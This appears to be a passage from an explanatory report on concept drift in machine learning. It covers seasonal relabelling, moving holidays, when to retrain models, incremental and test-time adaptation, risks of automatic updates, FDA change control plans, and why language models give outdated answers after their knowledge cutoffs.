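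On real data, they counted a customer as declining, in hindsight, if a full year's sales fell to half of the previous year's. For the larger accounts, the AUC was 0.764 with the new label and 0.643 with the old one. This supports the new label, but the hindsight definition is also a year-over-year comparison, so it probably favours that label. Including smaller buyers almost eliminated the difference (0.747 against 0.739). When they defined decline by the slope of sales instead, both models performed close to chance.

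Relabelling cut the list of shrinking accounts that staff had to follow up from 119 to 79. That saves work, but the 40 dropped accounts weren't necessarily healthy. The reduction may also depend on the month, because the old label marks fewer declines than the new one at April anchors. Relabelling might have lengthened a list drawn up then.

### What the correction costs

The year-over-year label needs 18 months of history instead of 12, so new customers go without a label for longer. An outage or a one-off order distorts comparisons for the following year. The label also stops flagging customers once their sales have declined and then stabilized at a low level, so the company kept a separate watchlist for them. Growing customers' sales must fall further before the label applies, because they were much lower a year ago. In simulations with growth of 1% a month and strong seasons, the label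 detected 70% of real declines, compared with 86% for the old label.

Islam and Mohammed compared it with other remedies on simulated customers, each with its own peak month:

| Label | History needed | False declines | Real declines found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after | 12 months | 9.2% | 82% |
| Same, adjusted for the average season of all customers | 18 months | 9.5% | 83% |
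| Same, adjusted for each customer's own season | 30 months | 0.0% | 90% |
| Twelve months before and after | 24 months | 0.0% | 95% |
| Year over year | 18 months | 0.0% | 91% |

The average seasonal pattern didn't help because the customers peaked in different months. Twelve-month windows worked best in this case, but they can miss a six-month slump followed by a recovery. They are a good choice for a company that can wait a year for an answer.

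### Holidays that move

Year-over-year comparisons of a month are reliable only if the same events fall in that month each year. Easter was on 5 April in 2026 and will be on 28 March in 2027. If the customer in the example buys 10 extra units for Easter, April sales fall from 30 units in 2026 to 20 in 2027, which looks like a loss of a third. A longer window reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Sales from April to September still fall from 130 units to 120, or about 8%.

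When Easter moves, a monitor that compares each week with the same week last year can raise two false alarms, one in this year's Easter week and one in the week when Easter fell last year. Lunar New Year also moves, between late January and late February. Ramadan starts about 11 days earlier each year, so its dates never match last year's. It takes about 33 years to pass through all the seasons, so the weather during Ramadan gradually changes too.

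The number of days until the holiday is a useful calendar feature here, unlike the month. People know the date in advance, to within a day or so for Ramadan. Official statisticians correct for moving holidays separately from the ordinary seasons, and Eurostat's *ESS Guidelines on Seasonal Adjustment* list this correction among the steps for preparing the data. But each year supplies only one example of the holiday. If it rained on one of the wholesaler's two Easters, her model can't separate the effect of the holiday from that of the rain. Many planners adjust such forecasts by hand.

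Stored models can be used without the date as an input, but they react too slowly to a short holiday. The method of Wu and colleagues chooses among stored examples according to the last 100 labelled cases, and it stores nothing shorter than 300 cases. At 20 labelled kiosks a day, it would take five days to react and 15 to store, so a four-day Easter weekend would end before the program reacted, though Ramadan would last long enough for both.

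Islam and Mohammed write that customers who depend on moving holidays need comparisons between the same points in the relevant cycle, such as one Ramadan and another, but they have not tested this.

### Seasons that change, and systems with one year of data

Seasons can drift too, as when warmer autumns keep the kiosks open into October. A year-over-year comparison still works well because it goes back only one year. In one of Islam and Mohammed's simulations, the peak moved by four months over six years. When seasonality was strong, the old label wrongly marked a decline in 28.7% of cases, while the year-over-year label did so in 0.2%.

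Remedies that learn the season from many years of data work less well when the seasons themselves change. A model that takes the month as an input learns the average of past Octobers, so the longer the records, the more its predictions lag behind a change. Adjusting for each customer's own season also worked worse on the Walmart and marketplace data, where seasons shift, than on simulated customers whose seasons never changed. A stored winter model also goes out of date unless the program updates it each time winter returns.

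With one year of data, there is no earlier season to compare with and no stored model to bring back. Adding a calendar feature is risky because the data covers each month only once. If the wholesaler's competitor opened in October, a model that uses the month as an input will treat the lost business as normal for October and predict it again next year. Daily and weekly patterns are much easier to learn, since a year contains 52 weeks.

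The best option is to use data from elsewhere. Most of the models that Raisch and colleagues tested started from a network trained on 450 other simulated houses, and had errors of about 0.09 degrees in their first year. A model trained from scratch had an error of 0.58 degrees. The wholesaler could likewise use winter records from another town, provided that the kiosks there follow the same seasons. The adjustment for the average season failed because the kiosks' seasons differed.

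### A rare season or an anomaly?

Some seasonal patterns are so brief that they look like errors in the data. Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, give the example of Wabush, in eastern Canada, where a rainfall pattern that is frequent every August is rare over the whole year. Methods that define "normal" by frequency in the full record therefore flag it as an anomaly every summer.

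AnDri, a program by Park and colleagues, groups stretches of data that are both similar and close together in time, so a pattern can count as normal if it is common for only a few weeks. It keeps a list of normal patterns and switches each one on or off according to how often it has occurred recently. It then compares new data only with the closest active pattern. Heavy rain can therefore be normal in August and suspicious in February. Park and colleagues report the largest gains on single series with short, recurring patterns like this seasonal rain.

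They also acknowledge that some cases are ambiguous. A recurring fault can look like the start of a new normal pattern, and data from mid-transition resembles neither the old pattern nor the new one. Waiting for more data helps when a pattern lasts for weeks, but not when it lasts a day. For the one-day brass-band festival, the wholesaler can ask the band whether it will be back next year.

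## When should a model be retrained, and can it adapt by itself?

Retraining too rarely leaves an outdated model in service. Retraining too often wastes money and can replace a good model with a worse one. An operator has five main options:

- retrain on a fixed schedule, such as once a month
- retrain when a drift detector raises an alarm
- use incremental learning, which updates the model a little after each labelled case
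- adapt the model to live data that has no labels yet
- predict how the model's parameters will change, and use the predicted values in advance

### The cost of a fixed schedule

Suppose the ice-cream wholesaler pays $2,000 each time she retrains, mostly for a consultant who checks the data and tests the new model. The kiosks' habits change slowly but steadily, so the daily loss from an outdated model grows by $10 each day. If K is the cost of retraining, c is the daily growth in the loss and T is the number of days between retrainings, she pays an average of

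cost per day = K/T + cT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, at

T = sqrt(2K/c)

With K = 2,000 and c = 10, the best interval is 20 days. She then pays $100 a day for retraining and loses $100 a day to staleness.

She doesn't need to get the interval exactly right. Retraining every 10 days or every 40 days would cost $250 a day instead of $200, and she would have to misjudge K or c by a factor of four to choose either interval. If each new model goes into service five days after its training data ends, she loses another $50 a day, but the best interval is still 20 days. She should stop retraining near the end of the season. With R days left, one more retraining saves at most cR²/4, which is less than its $2,000 cost once R is below 28.

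The formula assumes steady change. If the only change all year is the competitor's arrival, a 20-day schedule costs about $36,500 a year, and nearly all of it is wasted. Retraining on an alarm would cost $2,000, plus $2,000 for each false alarm. But an alarm can be slower than a schedule. When the competitor arrived after 20 stable days, the Drift Detection Method took nine days to detect the change, and after 500 stable days it took 32. Scheduled retraining would follow the change by ten days on average. Alarms are therefore most attractive when changes are rare and retraining is expensive.

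### When future losses are unknown

The wholesaler doesn't really know how fast her losses will grow. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, proposed forecasting them. They defined the total cost over a planning period as

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. If α is 0.1, a retraining costs as much as 10 extra percentage points of error for one period.

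The method starts with models trained on several past periods, each tested on later periods. A simple linear regression then predicts a model's error rate from its training date, the test date, the gap between them and measures of how far the data has shifted. The regression can also forecast error rates for models that haven't been trained yet. Each forecast is a probability distribution because there are too few past models for a precise estimate.

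At each step, the program adds up the possible future costs of retraining now and of keeping the current model, assuming that it will follow the same rule later. For each option, it estimates the total that these costs have only a 5% chance of exceeding, and it chooses the option with the lower estimate.

Regol and colleagues compared their method with drift detectors and with CARA, an earlier method that is also cost-aware. Their method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, averaged over a range of values of α. On electricity prices, wildlife photographs and one artificial dataset, its cost was roughly halfway between that of the next best method and that of a schedule chosen with perfect hindsight. On the other four, its cost was within 1% of the best alternative's, so the choice of method hardly mattered.

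The electricity data shows that a detector such as ADWIN isn't enough on its own, because it takes no account of the cost of retraining. When that cost was high (α = 0.9), the perfect schedule never retrained, the new method retrained 0.1 times on average and ADWIN, at its stricter setting, retrained once. When the cost was low (α = 0.1), the perfect schedule retrained 5.6 times and the new method 2.5 times, but ADWIN still retrained only once.

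Regol and colleagues also found that a wrong estimate of α did little harm, just as the wholesaler can misjudge K without losing much. A bigger weakness is that the forecasts depend on past patterns of decay. If the wholesaler's records don't include a competitor opening, the regression can't predict how one would affect her model.

### Does incremental learning make retraining unnecessary?

Incremental learning avoids the question of when to retrain by changing the model all the time. In its simplest form, the wholesaler's program keeps an estimate p of the chance of a large order on a hot day and corrects it after every hot-day order:

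new p = old p + r × (y − old p)

Here y is 1 for a large order and 0 for a small one, and r sets the size of the correction. When the competitor opens, the true chance of a large order falls from 80% to 50%. With r at 0.02, the estimate moves halfway from 80% to 50% in about 35 orders, which takes less than two hot days at 20 kiosks.

Faster correction makes the estimate noisier. With r at 0.02, random variation in orders moves the estimate by about 5 percentage points even when the true chance stays at 50%. Raising r to 0.1 lets the program halve its error in about seven orders, but increases the variation to about 11 points. The program also learns from anomalies. If the brass-band festival brings large orders from all 20 kiosks, the estimate jumps from 50% to 67% in a day when r is 0.02.

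*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) tested incremental learning in 3,933 simulated runs on artificial data and on records of network intrusions and consumer loans. The artificial streams had 10,000 cases, with drift starting at the midpoint. Each run allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. A new model took between 3 and 2,050 cases to train and deploy, and the old model kept making predictions until the new one was ready.

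Dasari compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining when an alarm sounded, either from ADWIN or because the recent error rate had crossed a threshold. In half of the comparison the model also learned from every case, and in the other half it stayed frozen between retrainings. The table gives accuracy after the drift began, averaged over all budgets, delays and types of drift.

| Data | Model between retrainings | Schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN | Never retrained |
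|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | learns from each case | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.4% |
| Artificial | frozen | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| Network intrusions | learns from each case | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| Network intrusions | frozen | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| Loans | learns from each case | 70.2% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Loans | frozen | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

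With incremental learning, the retraining policy made almost no difference. None of 54 comparisons met Dasari's standard for a practical difference, which required, among other things, a gap of more than 2 points. By the time a full retraining was ready, the model had already adapted.

This is strong evidence for incremental learning under favourable conditions. Dasari used a linear model, which is easy to update, and supplied the right label immediately after each prediction. A lender that waits years for labels can't update its model this way. The drift in the real data was also partly artificial, because Dasari joined records from different periods and injected further changes. Even under these conditions, incremental learning without retraining beat a model frozen between scheduled retrainings by only about 1 point on the loan data.

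### Do alarms beat a schedule?

For frozen models, the best policy depended on the type of drift. These are Dasari's results on the artificial data:

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrained | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a schedule did best under abrupt and gradual drift, while retraining after an alarm did best under recurring drift. In the recurring case, the relation between inputs and outcomes switched every 1,000 cases, and a schedule matched the switches only by chance. But the error threshold's 4-point lead over the schedule was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.14).

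The alarms' settings explain much of their poor performance. The threshold was an error rate of 27% over the last 200 cases, and Dasari put the normal error rate at 23.8%. Over that many cases, chance alone moves the error rate by about 3 points, so false alarms were almost inevitable. With short delays, this policy retrained the model an average of 11.7 times before the drift and never after it. A threshold of 40% would have prevented nearly all the false alarms and still detected the abrupt drift, after which a model that was not retrained was wrong about half the time.

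Longer delays improved the threshold policy from 49.3% to 71.7% under abrupt drift, which brought it level with the schedule. The program couldn't start a retraining while another was in progress, so it still had some of its budget left for the real change. A deliberate waiting period after each retraining would probably have the same effect.

ADWIN had the opposite problem. Dasari limited its window to 500 cases, although the method normally lets the window grow. By ADWIN's published formula, the error rates in the two halves of that window must differ by about 24 percentage points to trigger an alarm. When drift spreads over 1,000 cases, the halves differ by less than 10 points, too little to trigger one. The experiment therefore shows the risk of badly set alarms, but it doesn't show that retraining on a schedule works better than using well-set alarms.

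A schedule can also fail if each retraining takes longer than the interval between retrainings. With 20 retrainings planned over 10,000 cases, one is due every 500 cases. If 520 cases arrive before each one finishes, the program skips every second retraining and completes only half of the 20. The wholesaler should check that a new model can go into service before the next retraining is due.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) compared retraining on a schedule with retraining after an alarm from the ADWIN drift detector, using 13 streams in which labels arrived 800 cases late. When one retraining counted the same as one wrong prediction, the schedule did best on seven streams and the alarm on five. On the remaining stream, which consisted of poker hands and had little drift, the schedule led to 379 retrainings without benefit.

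Their results don't follow Dasari's pattern. On a real stream of insect-sensor data with recurring drift, a model retrained on a schedule was right about 54% of the time, and one retrained after an alarm was right 49% of the time. On a stream with artificial gradual drift, retraining after an alarm did better. When one retraining was counted as equal to 200 wrong predictions, no policy was consistently best across the streams. An operator can learn more by testing both policies on its own past data than by choosing one based on the type of drift.

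A program could also learn when to update a model. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) trained one on flight delays. The delay predictions had an F1 score of 0.21 under the learned policy, compared with 0.17 under a fixed schedule that updated about six times as often. But about 17.5% of flights were late, so predicting a delay for every flight would have scored 0.30. Because both policies scored below that, the result is weak evidence about which is better.

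Results from industry are more encouraging. *Robust Concept Drift Handling for Industrial Applications* (Trat, 2026) combined several drift detectors with several models that adapt automatically. This reduced errors by up to 44% when predicting how long forging steps take and by up to 61% when predicting furniture delivery times. These are the largest gains over any method in the comparison, so an operator should expect smaller ones.

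### When a shift doesn't call for retraining

Dasari also considered a fraud dataset with 590,000 payments but left it out of the main experiment. Of its 428 features, 190 shifted by a statistically significant amount between the first and second halves, but the model's accuracy did not consistently fall. If the test used all the payments, a gap of half a percentage point between the two distributions would have counted as significant, so many of the shifts may have been tiny.

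Retraining whenever features shifted would have wasted money here, and monitoring the model's errors didn't solve the problem either. Only 3.5% of the payments were fraudulent, and the errors were so irregular that the drift detector ADWIN used up its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations. The bank would do better to track recall and precision on payments it has investigated, and to retrain when a new model beats the old one on recent cases.

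Dasari excluded datasets where the shift didn't clearly harm the model, so the experiment compares policies only when retraining is needed and doesn't measure how much they waste on unnecessary retraining.

### Adapting to unlabelled data

Test-time adaptation changes a model using live inputs, before any labels arrive. One common method rescales the inputs so that their average and spread match those of the training data. Suppose the wholesaler's records average 20 degrees, and a new thermometer reads 3 degrees too high. The new readings average 23, so the program subtracts 3 from each one, which restores the model's accuracy.

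The same correction would do harm in the hot June. If the real average is 26 degrees, the program subtracts 6 and treats a 30-degree day as a 24-degree day. The wholesaler then loads too few crates, although her original model was right about hot days. The readings alone don't show whether the thermometer or the weather has changed.

Another method adjusts the model to make its answers to new cases more confident. This can help if most of its answers are still right. But after the competitor opens, the temperatures look normal and the model still predicts an 80% chance of a large order on a hot day, when the true chance is 50%. Making the model more confident would move its prediction further from 50%.

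Test-time adaptation is best suited to changes in how inputs are recorded, such as when a hospital installs a new scanner. It can't correct concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Regol and colleagues also note that adaptation methods can handle only a limited amount of shift.

### Predicting the next model

If a model's parameters change steadily, it might be possible to extrapolate their future values. Suppose each extra degree raised demand by 10 crates two years ago and by 11 last year. The extrapolated figure for this year is 12, which will be right if demand keeps growing but wrong if last year's rise came from a single new kiosk.

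Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea on neural networks for predicting and summarizing news, and on four of the datasets in *Wild-Time*. They trained each network on one period after another and saved its parameters each time. They then extrapolated in a straight line:

predicted parameters = latest + α × (latest − previous)

In this formula, α is the step size. A step of 1 repeats the last change in full, and a step of 0 keeps the latest model. Madaan and colleagues also tried interpolation, which averages past parameters, and downscaling, which shrinks the latest ones towards zero.

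No method consistently beat the latest model. Downscaling helped on the news tasks but did worse on the *Wild-Time* data. For news summarization, Madaan and colleagues used future data to find the best step, which a real operator couldn't do. The best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, so moving back towards the older model sometimes worked best.

One reason extrapolation performed poorly is that very different sets of parameters can make a neural network behave in the same way. The difference between two versions may then reflect chance variation in training as much as changes in the world. Starting each new version from the previous one reduced this problem and improved the results, but extrapolation still performed worse than the latest model.

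Madaan and colleagues left out more complex methods because they considered them impractical for large networks. The gains Cai and colleagues got from extrapolation on some of the same data may therefore be real. But an operator should test any such method against keeping the latest model, using only data that would have been available at the time.

### What can go wrong with automatic updates?

*Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that detect changes and correct themselves without continuous human oversight. Without that oversight, people may not notice when an update makes the model worse.

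The first hazard is that a retrained model can forget what it learned from older cases. On Dasari's loan data, incremental learning alone was right 71.5% of the time, while adding scheduled full retraining lowered this to 70.2%. Each retraining used only a small store of recent loans, so the new model lost some of what the old one had learned from earlier loans. The drop is small, but the operator would have paid for every retraining without gaining any accuracy. Keeping a sample of older cases in the training data reduces the risk.

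A model can also influence its own future training data. Suppose demand on hot days is 80, 100 or 120 crates with equal probability, and the wholesaler loads 100, the average. If she records deliveries instead of orders, her records show 80, 100 and 100, because she can't deliver more than she loaded. A model retrained on these records predicts 93 crates. She loads 93, and the next model predicts 89, then 86, then 84.

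The usual checks would miss this feedback. As the forecast falls from 100 crates to 84, its average error against recorded deliveries falls from 6.7 crates to 1.3, while average unmet demand rises from about 7 crates a day to 17. She can break the loop by recording how many crates the kiosks requested.

This problem is harder in medicine because a hospital can't simply record what would have happened without treatment. If a model flags a patient and early treatment saves her, her record shows that she survived. A new model trained on such records may learn that her symptoms are harmless. The hospital therefore needs at least to record which patients were treated because of an alert.

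Poisoning means corrupting the training data to change what a model learns. A rival who controlled five of the 20 kiosks could stop placing large orders on hot days. The share of large orders would fall from 80% to 60%, and an automatic update would cut the forecast for every kiosk. The wholesaler could catch this by testing the new model on kiosks she trusts before using it.

Accidental corruption can have similar effects, which Sadeghian and colleagues measured on a stream of 539,000 flights. An input filter caught 99.9% of blatant corruption, in which random values replaced the real ones, but only 0.5% of a subtler kind, in which some values changed units and others went missing. The subtler corruption raised the error by 4.1 points.

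Sadeghian and colleagues hoped to prevent the loss with a more cautious system, which tried each new model on a small share of cases and went back to the old one if the new one did worse. On the subtly corrupted stream, this system was right about 56% of the time, compared with 61% for simple retraining on alarms. But it was just as far behind on the same flights without corruption, so its caution about retraining explains the gap better than the corruption does.

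The experiment was also a weak test of going back to an old model, because the corruption lasted until the end of the stream and a model retrained on corrupted inputs therefore suited the inputs that followed. Retraining would do more harm if someone later repaired the fault and left the retrained model in place. When retraining required few resources, removing the trial stage improved results on 11 of the 13 streams, probably because good new models went into full service sooner.

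### Updating regulated products

Makers of regulated products can't always retrain when they like. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device can require a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The tests and paperwork raise K, the cost of retraining. If K rose from $2,000 to $200,000 while the daily loss from staleness still grew by $10 each day, the best interval between retrainings would lengthen from 20 days to 200.

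A predetermined change control plan can reduce this burden. In it, the manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The manufacturer must follow the plan exactly. For example, a plan might allow quarterly retraining of a model that detects sepsis, provided each new version still finds 90% of the cases in a fixed test set.

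The FDA issued guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 and a newer version in August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). An international forum of regulators has since published its own guidance on these plans for software, which Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes as an effort to harmonize the rules.

The FDA's position on monitoring drift is less settled. In 2025 it acknowledged that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions (Medical Device Network, *FDA Seeks Industry Feedback on AI Medical Device Safety Monitoring*, 2025). Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the whole life of a device, including monitoring after sale. In April 2026 the head of the FDA's device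 centre told MedTech Dive that the agency was still working on the final version. The agency's guidance agenda places it on the B-list of lower-priority documents.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for public comment on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Such a device can change when its maker retrains it or when another company updates the language model it relies on. The options for overseeing a change range from the manufacturer keeping its own records to the FDA authorizing the change in advance, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Change control plans are one possible mechanism. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the discussion paper is not even draft guidance, and that its ideas for controlling devices already on the market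 may require new legal powers.

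## Why do language models give outdated answers?

The ice-cream wholesaler can retrain her model every 20 days, but developers of large language models update them far less often. Training is expensive and, as Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMLagBench*, new data can damage what a model has already learned. A released model therefore usually stays the same until its developer replaces it. It can get news from after the developer stopped collecting training text only through the prompt or a web search.

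### Why the cutoff isn't a clean line

People keep writing about an event for years after it happens, so a model with a June cutoff has learned from five years of text about an event five years ago, but only from the first reports of what happened in May. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes model knowledge as thin on rare, recent or niche topics.

Language models give outdated answers partly because old pages outnumber new ones in their training text. Suppose a wholesaler supplied a town's kiosks for five years, and a competitor took over three months before the training cutoff. If ten web pages a month mention the supplier, the training text has 600 pages that name the wholesaler and 30 that name the competitor. Even if the cutoff came two years later, the count would be 600 to 270. Dates on the pages would help the model learn which name is newer, but many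 pages have no date.

Models also learn some information from after their stated cutoff date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this date may cover only the main body of training text. Developers later train the model on users' preferences between answers, and this newer data can contain a little information about later events.

### Stated cutoff, effective cutoff and release date

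A model's effective cutoff can be earlier or later than the one its developer states, and it can differ between subjects. Neither cutoff can be later than the model's release date unless the developer changes the model afterwards.

Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for its Claude models. The April 2026 version of its *Models overview* defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and the "training data cutoff" as the end of the broader range of training data. The last row of the table comes from *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's page on a model released in September.

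| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

The dates are the same for the two newest models in the table. Their last month is unlikely to be as well covered as earlier ones, so the matching dates probably mean that Anthropic considers the coverage good enough.

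It is easy to confuse a model's training data cutoff with its reliable knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a single date for each model, but that date is the training data cutoff for Haiku 4.5 and the reliable knowledge cutoff for Sonnet 4.6.

The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all four current models. OpenAI's *Compare models* gives cutoffs of 18 May 2026 for its most capable model and 1 June 2026 for its everyday one. The most capable model is probably GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*. If so, its cutoff was six months before its release. The gap was about ten months for a November 2025 preview of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google's *Gemini models* lists with a January 2025 cutoff.

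### Measuring the effective cutoff

An early method for estimating a model's effective cutoff used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Given several dated versions of the same page, a model should best predict the version closest to what it learned from. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) used this method and found that effective cutoffs often didn't match the stated ones. According to a summary by Pęzik and colleagues, it traced the mismatch to outdated pages in web crawls and to failures in removing duplicates. The method requires the model's probabilities for each word, which limits it to open models.

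*LLMLagBench* tests a model using only its answers. Pęzik and colleagues collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them, and kept 1,713 after checking them by hand. They wanted questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke, such as when an actor died. They told each model not to speculate and to answer "I don't know" if it didn't know. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the reference answer. Its scores agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions.

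A program called PELT then looked for dates at which the average score changed abruptly. Like ADWIN, it compares stretches of data, but it has the whole series from the start. In its common form, it divides the series into segments so as to minimize

cost = squared distances of scores from their segment's average + β × number of changepoints

Suppose the first 60 answers average 1.6 and the next 40 average 0.2. A changepoint between them lowers the sum of squared distances by 60 × 40/100 × 1.4², or about 47, so the program adds it if the penalty β is less than 47.

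| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's answer when asked | Measured changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |
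| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

For GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.1 8B, the measured cutoff is nine or ten months before the stated one. The size of such a gap can depend partly on which stated date researchers use. Pęzik and colleagues used January 2025 as the stated cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, but an earlier version of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives March 2025 as the end of the model's training data.

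Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff is often less reliable than using the developer's stated date. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, almost three years before its stated cutoff. That was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model, so GPT-OSS-120B may have repeated an outdated answer it learned from text about its predecessors.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two changepoints in one model may reflect separate phases of training. This is doubtful for the earlier changepoints, because 12 of the 35 models have their first one in February 2023, and the nine developers of those models are unlikely to have all ended a training phase in the same month. The questions may get harder at that point, or a source of web text that the developers share may contain less text from then on. The second explanation fits a little better, because harder questions would probably have lowered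 Grok 4's score too, and it stayed at about 1.7 out of 2 until late 2024.

The scores also don't distinguish missing knowledge from caution. A refusal doesn't match the reference answer, so a model that learned about an event but declines to discuss it scores as if it had never learned about it. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 29% of questions about events before its first changepoint, 47% of those about events between its two changepoints and 95% of those about events after the second.

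### Stale answers, inventions and denials

A model gives a stale answer if it still names the wholesaler as the kiosks' supplier after they have switched to another. If it names a firm that has never sold ice cream in the town, it has invented the answer. It can also deny that the supplier has changed when the user mentions it.

Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When they told it that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the stated one, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The model may therefore have denied the meeting because it was trained to respect its stated cutoff, not because it lacked the information. But in October newspapers had already discussed a November visit, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the model could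 have guessed the day.

An automatic grader can also wrongly accept a model's denial that an event happened. If asked for the date the boxer George Foreman died, a model trained before his death in March 2025 might answer that he is still alive. Pęzik and colleagues warn that their grading model could score this answer highly because it is reasonable given the training data.

How often a model invents an answer depends partly on how often it declines to give one. After its last changepoint, Gemma 3 4B declined only 13% of questions, compared with 46% for the 27B version. Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more prone to invent answers, but their other results don't fit this well. Ministral 8B declined 92% of such questions and Llama 3.1 8B declined 81%, while the far larger Grok 4 declined 77%. How the developer trained a model to handle uncertainty probably matters more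 than its size.

Outdated answers are hardest to notice when the question isn't about dates. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The answer relied on older, less protective American thresholds and left out the European Union's limit of 15 micrograms, which was adopted in February 2024, after the model's effective cutoff. An American employer might still want the American thresholds, but a European employer would have no hint that the EU limit was missing.

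### Which errors are most common?

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) sorted such errors. They took 1,342 facts about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and owners of companies from Wikidata, a public database that records when people and organizations held a role. They turned these facts into 3,511 questions, each about a particular year between 2010 and 2026. They then put the questions to six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

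A fact counts as changed if the holder in April 2026 differs from the holder at the model's cutoff. Suppose the question is who coaches a team in 2026, and A coached it until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C since then.

| Model's cutoff | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A | stale recall: already out of date at the cutoff |
| 2022 | B | obsolete-current: right at the cutoff |
| 2022 | D, who never coached the team | confabulation |
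| 2024 | A or B | anachronism: wrong, though the fact hasn't changed since the cutoff |
| 2024 | C | stable-correct |

Of the six models' 2,989 wrong answers about changed facts that fit these labels, 72% gave a name that matched nobody in the role's recorded history. Another 15% named someone who had left before the cutoff, and 13% named the person who held the role at the cutoff. These models invented names far more often than they gave stale ones, although gaps in Wikidata or unusual spellings may have made some real names look invented. More than half of the stale answers were already out of date at the cutoff, which is expected if old pages outnumber new ones.

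Larger models might well invent fewer answers, since they remember more obscure facts. Gemma 2 9B, the largest model in the study, gave 127 stale answers and 135 invented ones.

### Can a model's internal state show that a fact has changed?

Two towns could have identical histories up to the training cutoff, with the kiosks in only one of them changing supplier a week later. Training on text from either town up to the cutoff would produce the same model, and the same question would lead to the same calculations inside it, so inspecting the model couldn't show which town had changed. Label-free detectors face the same limit when P(y|x) changes but P(x) doesn't.

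What the model can contain is evidence from before the cutoff that a change was likely. The kiosks may have switched suppliers often, or their contract may have been about to expire. The simplest such estimate uses only the past rate of change:

chance of a change = 1 − exp(−ρ × years since the cutoff)

Here ρ is the average number of changes a year. If the kiosks changed supplier twice in the ten years before the cutoff, ρ is 0.2. The chance of another change is 18% within one year of the cutoff and 45% within three. A model could use this reasoning to warn that its answer may be outdated, if it knew roughly today's date.

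Elbadry and colleagues tested whether models' hidden states, the numbers they compute while processing a question, contain a better estimate. They trained a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + … + b

A positive score predicts that the fact has changed. Elbadry and colleagues trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the probe could do well just by recognizing recent years in the question.

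The probe's AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models and averaged 0.87. Methods based on the model's confidence, its consistency or signs of correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. These methods fail because a model can repeat an old name with great confidence. Of the answers already out of date at the cutoff, 31% came with less uncertainty than the typical correct answer.

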